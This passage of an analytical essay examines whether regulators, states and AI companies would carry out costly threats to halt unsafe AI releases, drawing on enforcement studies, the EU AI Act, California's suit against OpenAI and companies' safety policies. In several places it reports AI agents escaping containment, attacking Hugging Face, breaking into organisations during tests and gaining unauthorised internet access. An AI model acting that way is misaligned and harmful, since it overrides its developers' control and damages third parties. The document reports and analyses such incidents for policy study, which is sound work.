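Holder's remarks drew heavy criticism, and in 2014 Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to crimes. BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion. Prosecutors had first spoken to the banks' regulators to make sure that the banks would not lose their licences if convicted. This made convicting a bank less damaging, but it removed the consequence that banks feared most.

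### What the record leaves out

These cases may make enforcers look weaker than they are, because a threat that works produces no case to study. Suppose 100 firms each face a different enforcer, and 60 of the enforcers would order a halt that hurts them too. If firms know which enforcers would do so, the 60 firms facing them comply and the other 40 break the rule. A historian would find 40 violations and no halts, and might conclude that enforcers never carry out such threats. If 5 of the 60 complying firms then broke the rule by accident, the historian would find 5 halts in 45 violations, or 11%, although 60% of the threats were credible.

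Historians also choose which cases to write about, and a bank rescue attracts more attention than a small bank's orderly closure. On the other hand, some rules have no visible violations only because nobody wanted to break them, so a clean record is weak evidence of a credible threat. A better test is how other firms behave after a regulator punishes one of them.

### What a fine does to the firm next door

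Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward ran such a test in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). They used monthly water pollution records from American pulp and paper mills to relate each mill's violations to earlier fines against it and other mills in the same state. One additional fine was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the state's violation rate over the following year. Almost all of this fall came from the regulator's reputation, since mills that had not been fined responded almost as strongly as the one that had. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

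In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that even mills already polluting less than the law allowed cut their discharges further after regulators fined another mill. A state that imposes a fine may be getting stricter in other ways at the same time, so the fine may not explain the whole reduction.

If a halt deterred AI developers as much as a fine deterred paper mills, it would cut violations over the next year by two thirds. In the release example, each violation harms the enforcer by 6, so the halt would prevent 4 units of harm for each violation that would otherwise have happened. A halt with a net loss of 2 would therefore be worthwhile if the enforcer expected at least one violation without it, and a halt with a net loss of 18 would be worthwhile if it expected at least five. But the study is evidence only that punishment deters. It doesn't show that regulators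 will punish at a loss, because fining a paper mill costs a state little and doesn't close the mill.

The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat offenders more severely, much as in Harrington's model of a watch list. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, estimates that damage from air pollution would rise by 164% if the agency stopped doing this but kept total fines the same. The estimate comes from a model fitted to the data, since nobody has tried the change. It suggests that a regulator can deter many firms while reserving its severest treatment for a few.

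*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that bears more directly on the problem of costly penalties. The state's pollution regulator more than doubled its inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. Inspectors cited those factories for more than twice as many violations as the others, but the regulator imposed no more of its costly penalties, such as ordering a plant to close. It reserved these for extreme polluters, and the extra inspections did not find more of them. Average pollution did not fall significantly. Factories seem to have understood that most violations would go unpunished, as in the inspection game when punishment costs the regulator too much.

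### How a penalty becomes a settlement

An enforcer that dislikes both the penalty and the violation will welcome a compromise between them. Suppose the enforcer in the release example discovers the violation early, so that a halt averts 5 units of harm instead of 1. If nothing else changes, a halt leaves the enforcer 2 units better off than letting the violation pass, so the threat is credible and a firm that expects a halt complies.

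Now suppose the firm breaks the rule and then offers to withdraw the model from a third of its customers, which would reduce both the harm and its own gain by a third. The enforcer loses 4 if it accepts and also loses 4 if it orders a halt (6 + 3 - 5 = 4), so it will accept any slightly better offer. The firm then keeps about 2.7 of its gain of 4 and pays no penalty, so it breaks the rule. The threat of a halt was credible, but it no longer deters the firm because both sides prefer a deal to a halt.

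Polo and Rey (2022), in *Unilateral Practices, Antitrust Enforcement and Commitments*, analyse this problem in European competition law. Since a 2003 reform, a company under investigation has been able to offer changes to its conduct. If the Commission accepts these "commitments", they bind the company but not the Commission, and the case ends without a fine or a finding of guilt. Between 2004 and 2013, 27 of the Commission's 47 decisions on abuse of a dominant position ended cases this way.

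In Polo and Rey's model, the firm knows whether its business practice is harmful, but the enforcer has to guess. An investigation is expensive and may fail to find proof. If, as above, investigating costs 3 and averts 5 in harm on average when the practice is harmful, the enforcer investigates only if it thinks the chance of harm is at least 60%. Firms with harmful practices have more to fear from an investigation, so the prospect of one discourages them more than it discourages innocent firms.

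Settlements change this. If the enforcer is almost sure that the practice is harmful, only firms with harmful practices offer to settle, and the enforcer accepts. If it is less sure, firms with harmful practices and firms with harmless ones may both offer the smallest settlement it will accept. Polo and Rey find that allowing settlements weakens enforcement and makes society worse off when the practice is very likely to be harmful. When harm is less likely, the effect can be good or bad.

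Announcing that it will reject weak offers may not solve the agency's problem, because that policy can be just as time-inconsistent as the original threat. Polo and Rey cite earlier work by Choné and colleagues, who calculated the best policy for an agency to announce and found that the agency might not want to follow it once it had an actual case.

A settlement can still deter if it costs the firm enough. In the release example, any settlement that cost the firm more than its gain of 4 would be enough. Meta settled California's case over the harms of social media for $1.8 billion and conditional promises to improve its age checks, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. An outsider can't easily judge whether that exceeds what Meta gained from the conduct.

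### When the prospect of regulation is enough

A regulator might not need to impose costly penalties if firms behaved well to avoid intervention. Acutt and Elliott (2001), in *Threat-based Regulation and Endogenously Determined Punishments*, modelled a monopolist that would charge a price of 0.50 if left alone. The higher its price, the more likely the regulator is to intervene afterwards, and intervention is certain at 0.50. If the penalty is 10% of revenue for one period, the firm lowers its price only to about 0.487.

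At that price the regulator will still have to impose the penalty 97% of the time, so the threat is hardly working by itself. Acutt and Elliott get a much larger effect when the penalty rises steeply with the price and lasts for three periods. The price then falls to about 0.31, and the regulator steps in roughly 39% of the time. They assume that the regulator can enforce the penalty, and their model leaves out the cost of doing so. If imposing the penalty left the regulator worse off and the firm knew this, the price would go back to 0.50.

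A government's willingness to enforce a rule can also depend on the size of the industry. *Costly regulatory institutions of enforcement, extent of the market, and rational expectations* (2020) models the policing of companies' financial reports, where a strict regime costs less per company as the market grows. A government that can't bind itself in advance adopts the strict regime only once the market is large enough. For example, a regime that costs 30 to run and prevents 1 unit of harm per company is worthwhile with 40 companies but not with 20.

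Expectations can then be self-fulfilling. Investors who expect strict policing trust company reports and put in more money, so the market grows and the government has a reason to police it. If they expect weak policing, the market may stay too small to justify strict rules. In AI, growth can justify a bigger inspectorate, but it also makes some penalties more harmful, because halting a popular model hurts more customers.

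### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reported that the Commission could also evaluate models and restrict access to them from that date. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

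The first cases that could lead to such a fine arose just before the power to impose it took effect. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

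Formal requests were already a change from the AI Office's earlier practice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and dates its first formal requests to 24 August. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reported that the companies' replies about the summer's incidents arrived on 24 November and that the Commission had imposed no sanction. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information.

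Imposing a fine takes little of the Commission's money but may harm it considerably in other ways. Bloomberg noted that formal probes could worsen relations with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. The Commission could also lose in court. The Act exempts some research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the testing of models. Bloomberg's sources described a possible counterargument, that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research. Restricting a model would do more harm than a fine, because European customers would lose access to it, as users everywhere lost access to Fable 5 in June.

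Before it imposes a fine or a restriction, the Commission can ask questions, open proceedings, test a model and discuss remedies with its developer. These steps hurt the Commission little enough that its threats to take them are credible, and it takes them readily. On 2 December, the day an EU ban on AI tools for making fake nude images took effect, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

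A long series of steps also gives the enforcer many chances to stop. Suppose a fine requires four decisions to proceed, and the Commission has an 80% chance of proceeding each time. A violation then leads to a fine about 41% of the time, just above the 40% needed to deter the firm in the release example. At 70% per step, the figure drops to 24%. Requests for information deter on their own only if answering them hurts the firm, and the paper mills did not react to sanctions that carried no fine.

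The Act also allows settlements. If a developer in talks with the AI Office about remedies offers measures to reduce a serious risk, the Commission may make those measures binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The wording closely follows the competition rules that Polo and Rey studied. Their result would apply most strongly when the Commission already believes the developer is at fault.

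### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most advanced AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Enforcing a duty to publish or report doesn't take a product off the market, so it should hurt a state much less than ordering a halt would.

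The penalties are correspondingly small. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, lets its attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The fine alone would not deter a company that stood to gain more than $1 million by staying silent about one incident, even if the company were certain to pay it. Illinois's SB 315 relies on the same kind of disclosure, and there too deterrence is more likely to fail because a penalty would hardly affect a developer than because the state would be unwilling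 to impose it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It warns that acting too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Using SB 53 this way is the option to wait from the customer case, except that the state makes developers produce information in the meantime.

The Hugging Face attack tested how much information SB 53 would produce. California officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A developer that expects to pay for precautions anyway may want its rivals to pay for them too.

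California then acted under older laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta had first taken the lesser step of subpoenaing information, and he accuses the company of providing little more than public material. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that it had been open about the incidents and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

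California had a lot to lose by suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. An enforcer who bore all of that risk might well have held back. But California's voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and he does not have to balance the budget. On balance, suing may have hurt him little or even helped him, since many voters were worried about AI.

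At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That also made it easier for California to sue, because it would not be confronting the company alone.

California has sued OpenAI, but no court has ruled on the case yet, and Attorney General Bonta can still settle for less than the state is seeking. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger, because California courts have sometimes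 counted every misleading communication as a separate violation. The court-ordered changes could hurt OpenAI most, and they might also slow an industry the state depends on.

### A promise without a penalty

At the federal level, by contrast, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. As NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

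In the release example, this means replacing the penalty of 10 with whatever the firm would lose in reputation. If that loss is less than 4, the firm breaks its promise, however determined the government is. The accord has no enforcer, which is the only reason it avoids the problem of an enforcer that would rather not act.

The accord may become enforceable indirectly. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company's public safety assurances were deceptive. A state could bring a similar case against a company that signed the accord and then ignored it, if customers had relied on what it said. The state's lawyers could then cite the accord as a public promise, and an attorney general who had not signed it would decide whether to enforce it.

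## Would a company halt its own unsafe release?

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to police themselves, and most had already published safety policies that also rely on self-policing. In the release example, suppose a product team inside a developer wants to release a model, and the company's board or safety committee has said it will halt any model that skips the tests. The team takes the place of the firm, and the board or committee is the enforcer.

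Unlike a regulator, a committee belongs to the company that would earn money from the release. The committee, or the executives above it, can usually rewrite the rule, and they decide whether a model triggers it. But the committee often hears about a problem before the model is released.

### An enforcer that shares the gains

In earlier versions of the example, the enforcer counted none of the firm's gains or losses as its own. Suppose the committee counts half of them, because its members own shares or report to people who do. The committee then gets -6 + 2 = -4 if it lets the release pass and -8 - 3 = -11 if it enforces the rule, so the net cost of enforcing rises from 2 to 7. A harsher penalty makes the threat even less credible, because the committee counts half of the penalty as its own loss. Raising the penalty from 10 to 20 raises the net cost of enforcing to 12.

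The committee does much better if it can act before the launch. Suppose it learns a week ahead that the team has skipped the tests. Stopping the launch still costs 3, in broken contracts and idle staff, but it now averts all 6 units of harm, and the team loses only the 4 it hoped to gain. The committee gets -3 if it stops the launch and -4 if it doesn't, so it will stop the launch. The threat is credible even though the committee would like the money, and it stays credible unless the committee counts more than three quarters of the team's gain as its own.

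A halt at this stage prevents harm but does little to deter teams from breaking the rule. If the committee stops a team before the launch, the team's payoff is 0, the same as if it had complied, so it loses nothing by trying.

The committee's willingness to act also depends on the halt averting nearly all the harm. The halt costs it 3 directly and 2 in lost gains, so it has to avert at least 5 of the 6 units. If a rival is about to release a similar model without safeguards, much of the harm will happen anyway. If a halt averts only 2 units, the committee gets -7 by halting and -4 by letting the launch go ahead. In this "rival case", the net cost of enforcing is 3, so the threat is empty again.

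Delays can be very expensive for a real developer. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The company has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its directors now answer to many more people who would lose money from a halt.

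### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, says it was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. These frameworks contain if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon.

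Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". As in the release example, the company was threatening to halt its own work.

From the start, the policy had an escape clause in a footnote. It first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, so it would almost never have applied. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic broadened the clause in the policy's second version, of October 2024. The company could now lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then press the US government to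 regulate. After that, the promise to halt was firm mainly where halting would prevent most of the harm and the company had the least reason to break its promise.

Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic notes that the standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change came in version 2.2 of its safety policy, on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but an outside regulator would not normally let a company redefine a requirement just before having to meet it.

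Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by hostile states moved from Anthropic's own future commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

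In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. By July it had revised the policy four more times. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), apparently the latest, repeats a caveat about the industry-wide recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Would pausing alone have helped?

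Anthropic's main reason was that its rivals would not pause with it. It argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The rival case supports this argument, because a halt that averts only 2 units of harm isn't worthwhile even for a committee that cares about safety. Even if it ignored the money, the committee would lose 3 units to avert 2. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but add that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have moved others to act. Suppose a halt has a one-in-five chance of persuading the government to stop the rival too, which would avert the other 4 units.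 The expected harm averted rises from 2 to 2.8. That is still less than the 5 the committee needs, and slightly less than the 3 that would satisfy a committee with no interest in the money.

The weak point is the estimate of how much harm a halt would prevent, because outsiders can't check it and a company that gains from the release has a reason to underestimate it. Anthropic's argument also assumes that its place at the front of the industry makes the world safer, a belief that serves its business interests. If every developer reasons this way, all of them release their models, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped. Shared standards might solve this, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic is obliged, by its own reasoning, to push harder for regulation.

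The company's other reason was that the burden of responding to a trigger discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached one. This reason doesn't depend on what rivals do, and it is harder to dismiss as an excuse because it concerns a fault in the company's own judgement.

### Can a promise bind a company that can revise it?

Critics replied that Anthropic had shown its promise was worthless. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that it had broken promises "that people relied upon" and made itself harder to trust in future. In a second post he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

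A company that can revise its rule can avoid enforcing it, so the strength of its commitment depends on how much it would lose by revising the rule. Suppose that in the rival case the company would lose 5 in public trust if it openly broke its rule, 2 if it invoked an escape clause, and 1 if it rewrote the rule beforehand. Halting would mean a net loss of 3. If the only alternative were breaking the rule, the company would halt. But it would lose least by rewriting the rule, so it does that.

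The critics are therefore right about expensive halts, but the promise still works for measures with a net cost below 1, because the company loses less by keeping it than by getting out of it. This fits what happened at Anthropic. The company put its ASL-3 protections in place, which took a great deal of effort but was feasible, and Mowshowitz counts this among the policy's successes. It rewrote the policy when faced with defending its models against hostile states, which it considered prohibitively costly to do alone.

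A company also loses the least credibility if it rewrites a rule before anyone needs it. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, pausing while less careful rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". If it had waited until a model crossed a threshold, the same change would have looked like an evasion.

By then, the promise may also have helped Anthropic recruit researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If the pause was such a practice for some of them, Anthropic faced the same temptation as Kydland and Prescott's government with its patents, because the promise had already brought much of its benefit once the researchers joined. The next group of recruits can see how a company treated the last one, which discourages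 it from going back on its promises. It is difficult to tell how much this hurt Anthropic. Investors clearly did not abandon it, but they might prefer a company that won't pause.

Amodei also writes that if the company came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". In Schelling's terms this is closer to a warning than a threat, since a company that believed this would presumably want to stop. But only the company can say what it believes. A company can also halt without a pledge. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), nine months after dropping its promise to do so.

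Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it wouldn't follow. But they also think dropping the commitment makes an unsafe release more likely. These views are compatible if the old commitment could have tipped a close decision but couldn't have forced an expensive halt. In that case, dropping it removed some restraint on the company while giving the public a more accurate picture of how limited that restraint had been. Williams and Freund value the new reports and roadmap, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

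### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, when it revised the document in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it announced that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, acknowledged the adjustment publicly, assessed that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

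Outsiders can see that a rival has released a model, but OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its own adjustment adds to the risk. OpenAI can easily make the second judgement in its own favour, since a halt prevents little harm once a rival has already caused it. The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is probably the strongest condition, because it makes using the clause somewhat embarrassing.

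The clause also makes OpenAI's rule depend on its least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI would halt any unsafe release unless the clause applied, and each of 11 rivals independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The chance that none of them does is about 57%, so a team inside OpenAI still faces more than the 40% chance of a halt needed to deter it. If each rival's chance is 10%, the chance of a halt falls to 31% and the team goes ahead. Once OpenAI has relaxed its own rules, other companies with a similar clause may be able to cite OpenAI to justify relaxing theirs.

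Critics had doubts about more than the clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, praised the framework's clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement by early December. On 1 September it was still applying the existing framework to its Astra model, and on 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors models from research to release. Such a description can be useful,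 but a company can change practices it has only described without breaking a promise.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 takes a different approach. In it, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. The promise does not apply if people could cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model, so Meta needs no separate escape clause for rivals. When the promise does apply, the threat to halt is more credible because halting would prevent most of the harm. But it applies less often as rivals catch up, and several companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the others' models as a reason not to halt.

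### The incentive not to find out

A company can keep its rule and still avoid the halt if it never establishes that a model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 was its incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, because doing so would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and a test would show whether it has and how serious the danger is. If the model has crossed it, a halt is equally likely to leave the committee 2 better off or 3 worse off. If the rule requires a halt whenever a model crosses the threshold, the test is worth 0.1 × 2 - 0.1 × 3 = -0.1 to the committee, even if running it is free. The committee therefore skips the test, and no model is ever halted.

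If the committee can decide for itself what to do with the result, the test is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the committee runs it and halts one model in ten. A softer rule therefore leads to more halts than a strict one, because a committee that is free to ignore the result can't be hurt by knowing it. This is the best argument for Anthropic's revision. The conclusion changes if an outsider runs the test, since the strict rule then halts two models in ten. It also changes if the rule requires safeguards unless the company can rule out the danger, because skipping the test no longer helps. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

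Events in November 2026 tested this argument. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the technology's earlier rate of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had determined it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". In an earlier filing, it had suggested only that it might do so soon. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

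Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews, but not to a halt. Under the old policy, meeting the nearest equivalent threshold would have required much more burdensome protections, and a pause if Anthropic could not provide them. The company therefore declared the threshold met after it had reduced the obligations that follow, as the theory predicts.

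But the case has other explanations. AI had become more capable. Keeping quiet had also become riskier, because US law holds companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. Anthropic had also changed the definition in the meantime. The contents of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list updated thresholds for both AI research and new biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI's record is evidence against the claim that a company will always stay silent when declaring a threshold crossed would burden it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, although this required stronger safeguards. But OpenAI could still release Astra with those safeguards, and it made the declaration after the Hugging Face attack had shown publicly what OpenAI's agents could do.

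Companies may also fail to monitor their models simply because monitoring is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. If the monitoring finds a problem, the company may then have to pay for a halt as well.

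### Threats against individuals

The decision to declare that a model has crossed a safety threshold usually starts with a few people who run the tests. Suppose one of them finds that a model is dangerous. If she reports it, she delays a launch her colleagues have worked on for months and loses goodwill and promotion prospects. If she keeps quiet and someone finds out, she loses her job, which is five times as bad for her. She therefore reports the problem only if she thinks the chance of being found out is at least 20%. If she also owns shares in the company, a halt would cost her money too, and the chance would have to be higher.

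Protecting people who report makes it less risky for them to come forward. Anthropic has an anonymous channel through which staff can flag possible violations of its policy. California's SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel and prohibits them from retaliating against employees who assess safety risks and report serious dangers. Anonymity may not help much when only three people ran the test. It also doesn't change who makes the decision that follows, since the same committee still has to be willing to halt the release.

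Companies have sometimes threatened people who might speak out. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The threat did OpenAI little harm until it became public, when the damage led the company to abandon it and say it had never taken anyone's shares.

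Employees can also give up money by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares had fully vested and accused it of racing towards dangerous AI, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*. His resignation made headlines around the world, but Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing two months later.

Threatening to dismiss the manager responsible for an unsafe release can be more credible than threatening to halt the model. Suppose a manager skipped the tests, and dismissing her would cost the company 0.5, mostly to replace her. Dismissal doesn't undo any harm, so in a single encounter the company would rather keep her. But if keeping her would lead other managers to skip tests too, the formula for repeated encounters applies. The company then needs a discount factor of only 0.5/(0.5 + 6), or about 0.08,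 to make dismissal worthwhile, compared with 1/4 for a halt with a net cost of 2. If the manager gains 1 from the release and loses 5 if the company dismisses her, a 20% chance of dismissal is enough to deter her.

Dismissal works less well for people the company badly needs. A star researcher might have an offer from a rival by the next morning, so dismissal hurts her little and the company a lot. It also works badly if senior executives wanted the release, because they may dismiss the manager to satisfy the public while continuing to reward others for meeting the same deadlines. And managers who fear for their jobs have one more reason to discourage testing.

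### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

A board can face the same difficulty when the person it wants to punish runs the company. On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled the business, and they had the legal power to dismiss him. Most of them held no shares in the business, so unlike the committee in the release example, they did not share the gains.

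The board faced severe consequences for using that power. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave unless the board resigned. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Their threat was credible because Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

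The directors could have held out, but they would have achieved little. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work at a company the board did not control. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably have concluded that holding out would prevent no harm.

The case is weaker evidence about what a board would do with an unsafe model. A law firm reviewed the events for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that a breakdown in trust, not worry about product safety, caused the dismissal. It also found that the old board had not expected to destabilise the company, so the directors seem to have misjudged the consequences when they voted. They also gave the staff almost no explanation. A committee that halted a model and showed employees the test results might keep the support of more of them.

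## What do the halts of 2026 show about future threats?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all halted some of their own work in 2026, so outsiders can now judge them by their actions as well as their promises. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them before then.

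OpenAI's halts began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the models it meant to release next. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During this pause, it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers worried about unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO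 announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates that decision to 28 September.

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its best-known halt was to pretraining, the first stage of training. Amodei wrote in a November essay that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had also delayed a launch, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

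| Date in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | About four months | Cyber safeguards not ready | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack; Astra's possible cyber abilities | "Great cost and delays" to research; no figure |
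| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | More evidence of safe behaviour needed | No separate figure |
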